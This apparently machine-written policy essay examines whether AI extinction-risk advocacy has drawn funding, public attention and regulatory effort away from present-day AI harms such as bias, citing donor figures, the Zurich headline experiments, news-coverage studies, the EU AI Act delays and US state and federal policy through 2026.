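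The critics would have a stronger case if donors had moved their money from present-day harms to extinction risk after 2023. An earlier edition of the LessWrong bulletin, also titled *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), says that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence "hasn't yet translated" into much money from newly convinced donors. The open letters apparently persuaded few donors to switch causes, and the increase in giving came mostly from people who already feared extinction.

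Another possible loser is global poverty, which Torres has accused effective altruists of neglecting for AI. Coefficient's figures allow a rough check. Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says its total giving rose by over 50 percent that year. If both statements count the same money, at least a third of the 2025 total, or about $333 million, was new. Its AI commitments grew by $183 million. In Häggström's terms, the supply grew by *g* and AI safety took *a* of the increase, so the other causes gained

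*g* − *a* = 333 − 183 = 150 million dollars,

or somewhat more. Part of the new money came from outside, as Coefficient more than doubled what it directed for donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, to over $200 million. Its other causes might have gained even more without AI, of course. But the poor did not pay for AI safety in the sense of receiving less than the year before, unless Coefficient cut global health while expanding everything else, and GiveWell's plans make that unlikely. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

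Safety donors do exclude critics from particular programs. In September 2026, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to start new organizations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It automatically filters out proposals that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI, so a plan to audit welfare software would be rejected however good it was. The program doesn't divert money from such work, because the money was never available for it, but that distinction may matter little to an applicant whose proposal is one of 325 in Europe.

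### People and posts

Even if safety donors leave the critics' grants alone, they can still hire people the critics need. A doctoral student can write only one dissertation, and safety donors spend heavily on reaching students. Coefficient pays for training, mentorship, events, groups and career advice, and it has promised $10 million for an institute that the mathematician and Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

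Pay also matters, because if both fields want the same programmers, the richer one will usually get them. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. One year's share of Ford's latest grant to DAIR, $550,000, would pay two engineers at the bottom of that range.

Safety money could most plausibly hurt work on present-day harms by drawing away students who would otherwise have done it, but grant totals can't measure that. A researcher would have to compare students who took safety fellowships with similar students who narrowly missed out. If those who missed out went on to study fairness, that would support the critics' claim. But many might have joined AI companies, in which case the fellowships drew people away from an industry the critics distrust.

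Fear of extinction did not dominate academic AI research in 2023. Hooker told VentureBeat that it was a "fringe topic" at a leading machine-learning conference that May, and that the few researchers who raised it felt marginalized. She was criticizing the press for treating a minority view as the dominant one, but her account also counts against the idea that academics had to profess the fear to get funding.

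Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, explained in the same article why the two groups seldom competed for money. Safety organizations raise funds by convincing donors that the risk is real, while researchers like him do so by convincing government agencies and companies that better software will help science, health care, the economy and defense. He offered this as a reason to examine the safety groups' incentives, though he did not doubt their sincerity. If he is right about the sources, a grant from Moskovitz to a safety group does not reduce the government money available to professors.

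That separation has since become less clear. Manifund mentions a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the UK government's AI Security Institute for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The fund's backers include safety donors, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The sum is small compared with a national research budget, but the government chose to lend the fund staff and prestige that could have gone to other work.

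The American cuts came from the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programs, not from people who fear extinction. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, began canceling grants that it said no longer fit its priorities. These were grants on diversity and misinformation, topics that cover some work on present-day harms. Trump himself later called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

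### Ethics teams inside companies

Within a single company, ethics and alignment staff could compete for the same budget. At the Truthdig event, Gebru contrasted OpenAI's announcement of a "huge AGI alignment group" with its treatment of the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs. Several large companies were also cutting ethics staff around that time.

The timing of the cuts to tech companies' ethics teams doesn't fit the claim that the letters of 2023 caused them. Twitter laid off its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, when Musk had just bought the company and dismissed about half its employees. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in layoffs that ended in March 2023, shortly before the pause letter. Gebru's job at Google had ended in 2020 in a dispute over a paper. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team after the letters, in November 2023, but it moved most of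 the members to work on generative AI products, and its chief executive was not among the company heads who signed the statement on extinction.

OpenAI promised its long-term safety team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, but disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and said that safety had come second to products. Ethics teams and long-term safety teams both seem to have lost out to product development.

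Still, some alignment work has an advantage when companies set budgets. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and engineers then adjust the model toward the answers people prefer. This makes a chatbot more obedient, and so easier to sell. A team that reports on whom the chatbot harms can't offer a similar commercial benefit. Bender counts the rating work as part of the hidden labor behind AI, so a method that safety researchers helped develop has added to the demand for work that the critics call exploitative.

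Gebru's losses included time. She described herself as a technologist who reads about cosmic futures only when she absolutely has to, and said of longtermism that "now we're wasting our time trying to get rid of it." Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that he was tempted to draft a reply to the statement on extinction, but thought it better for his work and his mental health to carry on with things that mattered. The time critics spend on replies doesn't appear in any budget. They choose to spend it, though many would say that staying silent would be worse.

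### When company shares become donations

Company money and safety donations are getting harder to tell apart, which makes Gebru's way of counting more reasonable than it was in 2023. According to the blog The Counterfactual, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth $180 billion, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. One percent of that stake would be $1.8 billion, about as much as all of Manifund's funders together expect to give in 2026. Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies might be reluctant to pay for research that could lead to a lawsuit against one. Some in the field already worry about this, and the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

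The OpenAI Foundation is also the first very large donor whose own program covers both sides of the dispute. Its "AI resilience" work includes the safety of AI models and protection against engineered diseases, but also AI's effects on young people, and it is developing a separate program on AI's economic effects. Within one budget, money spent on one purpose is unavailable for another, and outsiders could see from the grants which purpose gets more. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them.

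## Has extinction talk taken attention from present-day harms?

The claim that extinction talk diverts attention is hard to check, because attention leaves fewer records than money does. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make a careful version of it in *AI and the falling sky*, published in the Journal of Medical Ethics. They argue that existential risk grabs headlines, so people give it too much weight, which diverts attention from immediate threats. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker, a bioethicist, said she was most concerned about "what's not being said and where the spotlight isn't." She said most people in the tech industry needn't worry that a sexist or ableist algorithm will turn them down for a job or a bank loan.

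Jecker and her co-authors write about "doomsayers" and "calamity thinking", but they do not call the fear of AI extinction a faith or a cult. They open with a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare, the hare decides the earth is ending, and the other animals join the stampede. The tale describes a mistake, not a religious belief, and their argument relies on conflicts of interest and fairness. AI companies profit from AI, so the authors do not want the companies' leaders to lead public debate about its ethics. They also think a debate led mostly by white men from rich countries will miss harms that fall on other people. One of their examples is Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people lack internet access and the average household produces no digital data, so AI systems built from such data leave those households out.

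Other critics have made both charges together. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the Nature editorial, quotes critics in The Washington Post who said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research" and that the people making them obsess over one catastrophe at the expense of others. Jecker and colleagues don't rely on the comparison to religion. They end by asking people to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, a request few safety advocates would refuse.

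Jecker and colleagues' evidence is mostly about who does the talking, and they do not measure where attention went. They cite a 2023 Nature poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 69 percent worried that AI tools would lead researchers to rely on patterns without understanding them and 58 percent worried about entrenched bias. They take this to show that harms short of extinction trouble many people. It could equally suggest that that year's open letters had not distracted these scientists, although the poll was about AI in science, where extinction would hardly come up. Jecker and colleagues also complain that people who discuss existential risk from AI rarely mention other threats to humanity, but the 22-word statement they quote names pandemics and nuclear war.

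### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited participants through the survey site Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

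One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences between the groups' answers would come from the content and not the writing. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, judging whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

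The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested (Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance). Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
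| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted readers from present-day harms, ratings of immediate harm should fall, but only one of the seven did. In the second experiment, readers of extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A critic could fairly call this a sign of distraction, but the fall did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead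 of one chosen at random. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

In the third experiment, participants overall considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered the immediate harms more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. A catastrophe for humanity would presumably matter more than a biased decision, so the ratings probably reflect a loose sense of concern more than a considered judgment.

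The article's title makes a firmer claim than its results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which roughly matches the results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post written from the safety side, went further, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

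Five headlines are a brief exposure compared with years of news, and a longer exposure can have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard book talk followed by a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent, and estimates changed most among those who knew least about the subject. People who choose to attend such a talk, and whose median estimate is already 50 percent, are not typical readers. Still, the size of the shift suggests that the effect of the Zurich headlines may understate how much sustained coverage changes beliefs about extinction, and perhaps other beliefs.

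The experiments also provide little evidence about action. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second experiment they asked about support for AI policies, but the main article does not report the results. Even the petition results could not show which kind of harm had gained support, because a call for "responsible AI" would appeal to people worried about either kind.

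The largest gap in the evidence is between individual readers and institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, takes the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and agenda-setting. The review contrasts the result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". The two findings are compatible because an editor has to choose one lead story even if readers can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias.

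### Searches and followers in 2023

The December 2023 study that Swoboda and colleagues relied on used online signs of people's interest. Its author disclosed working in AI governance, closer to the safety side.

The first indicator was Google searches. People looked up Gebru, Bender, Whittaker, Joy Buolamwini and the researcher Deborah Raji at least as often during and after the spring of the open letters as before. The same was true of five organizations that work mostly on present-day harms. The author then estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches on other topics, using a model in which interest in each topic depends on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and unrelated causes. In this model, a rise of one standard deviation (a typical swing) in searches about existential risk increased searches for Bender by 0.4 standard deviations and for the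 Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, and reduced searches for "copyright" by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

The author thought copyright was the only topic that might have lost attention, and doubted even that because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at about −0.1, and its margin of error (−0.24 to −0.02) excluded zero. The effect is small, and searches for "AI ethics" still rose by a full standard deviation after the letters. The author acknowledged that the model surely left out some causes and called the evidence weak.

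The second indicator was followers on Twitter, now X. The critics gained followers faster during and after that spring, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan. The author counted this as attention to present-day harms, which is generous, since people may have followed Bender because she was arguing with safety advocates. A reporter who asks her to respond to claims about extinction gives attention to a critic, but perhaps very little to the workers who filter a chatbot's outputs. The controversy could have made the critics better known without drawing more attention to present-day harms.

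### What the news covered

Counts of news stories measure the subject more directly. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o picked out the 16,312 that described a negative effect of AI and sorted the effects by type. An article could count under several types.

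- Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent.
- Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9 percent. Within this group, discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0 percent of all the articles and privacy in 13.6 percent.
- Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI, appeared in 14.2 percent.
- Content safety risks, such as sexual abuse material, appeared in 8.3 percent.
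- Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent, or about 1,180 articles.
- Environmental risks appeared in 1.9 percent.

Discrimination and bias received nearly twice as many stories as existential risk over a period that includes both open letters. These totals do not support the critics' claim that the press is fixated on doomsday. The claim fits better for the environment, which received about a quarter as many stories as existential risk even though data centers were already using a great deal of power and water.

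The study has several limits. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, because many were behind paywalls. GPT-4o often chose a different category from the human coders, so the researchers dropped half of their twelve categories as unreliable. One of these was for structure and power, so the results don't cover the concentration of power that worries the critics. The count also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page twelve. Because the study reports one total for almost three years, it can't show whether stories about bias became rarer in the weeks when extinction was in the headlines.

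The same team's second study shows why a category's size can mislead. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted articles from six countries into seven broad types of risk. Extinction falls under safety, failures and limitations, which 20.0 percent of the American articles mentioned, compared with 37.3 percent for socioeconomic and environmental harm. Within the safety category, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote about the end of humankind and the loss of control over civilization.

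Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1 percent of the articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-leaning ones. Some of the right-leaning outlets' stories complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of color, or that ChatGPT favored leftists. The left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of color and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. A count of stories about "bias" can therefore overstate attention to the concerns of critics such as Gebru.

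### Who counts as an expert

Both counts stop in October 2024, nearly two years before Coxon's resignation put extinction at the top of the news. By late September 2026, the radio program On the Media had devoted an episode to the subject, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). In an Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) wrote that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, more harshly accused the press of telling the public that software had become as aware as a human and was about to kill everybody. If reporters did write that, they went well beyond what Coxon and Hubinger had said.

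The critics also objected that month to whom the press treated as an authority. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball writes that journalists uncritically believe people from the industry, whether they promise paradise or warn of doom, while ignoring critics or putting them in a "sceptics box". His example is Hinton's appearance on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent "not unreasonable" and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball was dismayed by how few reporters asked where such numbers came from.

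Bender had already made a related complaint in a 2023 article for Scientific American, where she and Hanna argued that too much published AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from academic groups with heavy industry funding, and that much of it is junk that nobody can reproduce. If they are right, a reporter who searches for experts by their publications will tend to find someone with company ties.

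Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, since most of their predictions have been wrong. Ball is partly right, because training a model does not teach anyone to put a probability on human extinction, and a presenter should ask how Hubinger reached 10 percent. But only people inside a laboratory can see how its unreleased models behave. The conflict of interest that Jecker and colleagues describe is also weaker for Coxon and Hinton, who gave up their jobs before speaking out. Bender asks for "many different kinds of expertise", which is more reasonable than discounting the insiders altogether.

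This complaint could be true even if the number of stories about present-day harms rises each year, because extinction might still be the only risk for which the evening news interviews a Nobel laureate. Checking this would require recording whom each story quotes and how it describes them, but Allaham and colleagues counted only risks.

### Which warnings move people

Safety advocates have their own reasons to doubt that talk of extinction engages the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper comes from campaigners who take extinction seriously. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as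 a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety.

They offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and they struggle to care about a danger unlike anything in their lives. Google search data seem consistent with this. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the 22-word statement and the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on a child who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

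Some figures on public concern about losing control of AI are hard to reconcile. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, cites Seismic for a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years, despite more messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, who also cite Seismic, say that concern has held steady at around 60 percent. The polls may have asked different questions, but neither figure should be relied on much until someone explains the difference. The message test and the five-country survey also predate Coxon's resignation.

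If warnings of extinction leave most people unmoved, they are unlikely to have drawn much public concern away from bias or surveillance. Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigners instead warn about jobs and children, to make AI matter more to voters and so create "policy demand" for rules that would reduce all the risks. An AI ethics critic might welcome the extra pressure, or might suspect that safety advocates would use it to push for rules on future systems. The proposal also doesn't help every issue the critics raise, since the paper lists bias with extinction among the things that can seem abstract and far removed from daily life.

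The case is different for people in government, universities and think tanks. The Inquirer reports that over the past decade wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which produced a supply of people who took jobs in AI companies, academia, think tanks and the federal government. The turn to online video creators, which the newspaper also describes, is a recent change of strategy. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions largely determine policy on subjects the public ranks low, as it ranked AI in their survey.

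## Has extinction talk taken regulators' effort from present-day harms?

Lawmaking is the disputed resource most likely to be fixed in supply. If extinction talk has displaced anything, the order in which governments have made and enforced AI rules is a good place to look for evidence.

At the 2023 Truthdig event, a listener asked Gebru which policies skeptics of a pause should support. She answered that behind the cosmic talk, AI companies do "mundane day-to-day stuff" that "normal agencies that have jurisdiction" can regulate. Officials could make companies prove they hadn't trained on stolen data and make it harder to exploit workers. She also wanted companies to ask before using people's data instead of leaving people to opt out. She was still making this argument in October 2026, when she called the companies' lobbying "a ploy for regulatory capture". On this view, companies that present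 AI as a new and almost godlike power persuade lawmakers to plan for future machines and forget the laws that already apply.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, under President Biden, makes much the same legal argument. In *Slippery slop*, she points to product liability law, which covers defective or dangerous goods; tort law, which forbids negligence and recklessness; and consumer law, which forbids unfair and deceptive practices. People have already sued AI companies under these laws, and several judges have allowed the cases past the initial stage. In September 2026, as executives were calling for a slowdown, she warned that discussions about "new legal regimes" should not distract from existing laws, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*.

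Khan, who has run a regulator, warns of diversion, but her claim differs from Gebru's. In her account, talk of any new law distracts people, so a campaign for a new anti-discrimination statute could too. She also takes the dangers seriously and wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced AI systems.

Existing law might not give Gebru everything she wants, either. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the United States has spent decades stretching laws written for other industries to cover technology companies, and has never properly regulated the data, cloud and search markets that AI depends on. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so requiring companies to ask before they train on people's data would probably take an act of Congress.

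### What would count as capture?

Regulatory capture usually means that an agency serves the companies it is supposed to supervise. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. Gebru uses the term more broadly, for rules that companies design for themselves. The voluntary accord she was discussing created no agency to capture, so "avoiding regulation" might describe it better.

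The same Townhall column, which sides with David Sacks against the AI companies, explains why a large company might welcome some rules and not others. An audit costs roughly the same for any company. A $10 million audit would take 0.02 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and half the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so a company with hundreds of millions of customers can't treat it as a small fixed expense. The column points out that Dario Amodei asked for audits in his September essay and did not mention product liability.

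Amodei's proposals have since become stricter. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account on a conservative blog, summarizes the legislative principles he published on 30 November. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a model's training as well as its sale. Khan's earlier description of Amodei as proposing that companies police themselves fits this plan poorly.

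But the tests in his plan cover biological and cyber dangers, loss of control and other threats to national security. A company could pass all of them and still sell software that rejects Black job applicants. This supports Gebru better than the general charge of capture does, because companies that help write the rules can leave out harms that would be expensive for them to fix.

The companies also disagree about which rules they want. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body to oversee AI, modeled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Celebitchy's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang convinced Trump to block AI regulatory agency* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia each lobbied Trump against the proposal because they feared it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Trump did not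 go ahead with it. The episode supports the suspicion that company heads judge rules by which companies they favor, and suggests that companies that warn of catastrophe can't count on getting the regulator they ask for.

### Europe delays its rules on hiring

The critics' best example is the European Union. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening CVs, grading exams and assessing loan applications. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026.

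| Rules in the AI Act | Start date | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models | August 2026 | No delay |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | December 2026 | Four months later |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | December 2026 | New rule |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | December 2027 | Sixteen months later |
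| Duties for high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | Postponed |

Officials can now enforce rules on the most powerful models, while people rejected by hiring software must wait more than another year for the act's full protection. We would expect this if extinction talk had diverted regulators' effort from present-day harms. When the law passed, the trade publication ComplexDiscovery noted that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would gain its full enforcement powers on schedule.

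The two sets of rules are not neatly split between extinction and other harms, though. All makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, which is close to what Gebru and her co-authors asked for in 2023. Models that pose a "systemic risk" are subject to extra duties, and the act's definition of that risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The new ban on sexual images also concerns a present-day harm. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company.

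The Commission gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were not ready, and many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) adds that the Commission's consultations found guidance and compliance tools missing. The Commission estimated that the new dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

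Europe's worry about competitiveness was at least as important. In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, argued that heavy regulation was holding European companies back, and EU leaders then called for a "simplification revolution". The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, lists ten packages of amendments that followed, covering farming, chemicals, defense, cars and AI, among other subjects. Because the same effort changed rules that have nothing to do with AI, the AI delay would be easy to explain even without warnings about extinction.

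Industry also lobbied for the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, compared the Commission's texts with the lobbyists' papers. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) puts the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. The civil liberties group Liberties also blames the governments of the United States, Denmark and Germany.

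A match between a law and a lobby group's proposal doesn't prove that the lobby wrote the law. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, proposed fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the final law has both. But the Commission had already named those dates as the latest possible ones, so the association only had to ask for them to be fixed.

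That lobby's other demands are evidence against the idea that companies used the fear of catastrophe to escape rules on present-day harms. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) quotes the lobby's complaint that the Commission had not raised the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk. A higher threshold would free more models from the extra duties. The lobby wanted weaker rules on both powerful models and hiring software, and it got more of what it wanted on hiring software.

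Companies that use AI also have their own interests. A companion proposal on data protection would make it easier for companies to let software alone decide matters such as loans or dismissals. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl conclude that insurers, more than the technology giants, drove that change. Insurers that want to automate their decisions have no need for talk of AI extinction.

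Niestadt's briefing describes the views of telecoms companies, small businesses, consumer groups, doctors, privacy regulators and academics. None of those it covers wanted the delay so that officials could concentrate on catastrophic risk. Extinction talk could still have diverted effort less visibly, because the Commission had to give companies guidance on high-risk systems while it was also preparing to supervise general-purpose models. If it moved staff from the first job to the second, extinction talk might have contributed to the missing guidance. Records of how the AI Office divided its staff would help settle this, though they wouldn't explain why national governments failed to name their authorities.

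### American states pass both kinds of law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

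The same states have also passed laws on present-day harms. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and applicants. In 2026 California barred employers from relying on AI alone to decide to fire someone. Frontier bills evidently don't always push workplace bills aside.

Colorado did worse. In 2024 it passed what MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, calls the first comprehensive state AI law. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In March 2026 MacCleery wrote that they had just removed its most important parts: the ban on algorithmic discrimination, the duty of care, and the requirement to assess a system's impact. She reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken the law, and quotes a state senator, Julie Gonzales, telling her colleagues that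 all 35 of them had felt "the stunning brunt of AI leverage".

MacCleery advocates stricter regulation, but lobbying is a plausible explanation because the law would have bound so many organizations. A frontier-model law applies to perhaps a dozen companies, most of which already publish safety plans. A law against algorithmic discrimination applies to employers, banks, landlords and insurers, and each of those industries has lobbyists. Rules on present-day harms would therefore have met more opposition even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

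A critic could argue instead that because frontier laws cost companies little and let a legislature look active, lawmakers may feel less pressure to pass the harder kind. Frontier laws would then displace other laws by satisfying lawmakers, not by taking up their time. This could have happened in a state where a governor signed a frontier law and then let a bias law die, but Illinois and California also passed some protections for workers.

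State legislators also show no sign of having lost interest in present-day harms. EPIC's *Trump's Federal Trade Commission Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech* (2026) excerpts a Truthout article that counts roughly 1,500 state bills in 2026 to protect consumers from AI. They include bills against deepfake impersonation and bills on how chatbots affect mental health, especially children's. Most will fail, as most bills do, so the count shows what legislators want to be seen working on rather than what they enact.

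### Washington turns against both

The federal government's change of direction began before the alarm of September 2026. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had dealt with algorithmic discrimination and required the makers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The revocation was a loss for both critics and safety advocates.

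The legal scholar Spencer Overton attributes the turn against bias work to party politics. In *How Trump's AI Policy Promotes Ethnonationalism* (Hendrix, 2026), he argues that the administration abolished safeguards against biased algorithms and recast work on the problem as an ideological threat to innovation. This fits the FTC's 2026 proposal for a policy against "woke AI", though his broader claim that the administration's policy serves ethnonationalism is more contested. Gebru's plan depends on ordinary agencies using their existing powers, but the FTC was preparing to use its powers against companies that try to correct bias.

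The White House also wants to limit state regulation. According to MacCleery, the administration's March 2026 framework asks Congress to override state AI laws, create no new regulator, shield developers from liability and rely on existing sectoral rules. That reliance resembles Gebru's view of existing agencies, but with less liability and enforcement. The override would threaten both California's frontier law and state laws on discrimination, so safety advocates and their critics both have reason to oppose it.

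Warnings about catastrophe have had some effect in Washington, mostly through informal pressure. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after private negotiations. This took some officials' time, but it seems unlikely that this administration would otherwise have spent that time investigating hiring software.

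In September the warnings led to the voluntary accord. Trump called it "morally binding" though not legally so. Khan called it "laughably toothless" in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). She compares such promises to the oversight schemes Meta set up for itself from about 2018, which she thinks were meant to forestall government scrutiny. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had hidden evidence that its products harmed children.

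The accord is good evidence for part of Gebru's charge, because public alarm about AI produced an event at which the companies promised to supervise themselves. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying two weeks earlier that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules than the people building AI. His remark shows how a politician can use the companies' reputation for special knowledge as an excuse to defer to them. Representative Ted Lieu replied that by the same logic Congress could never regulate medicine or airplanes.

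Still, Johnson also argued that strict rules would let China overtake the United States, a reason unrelated to the companies' mystique. Trump rejected regulation while calling AI extinction a hoax, so fear of extinction can hardly explain why he neglected bias. The dispute over Hassabis's proposal shows that some companies wanted more than the accord gave them. Rivalry with China and lobbying by the companies that wanted no regulator explain the accord's weakness better than extinction talk does.

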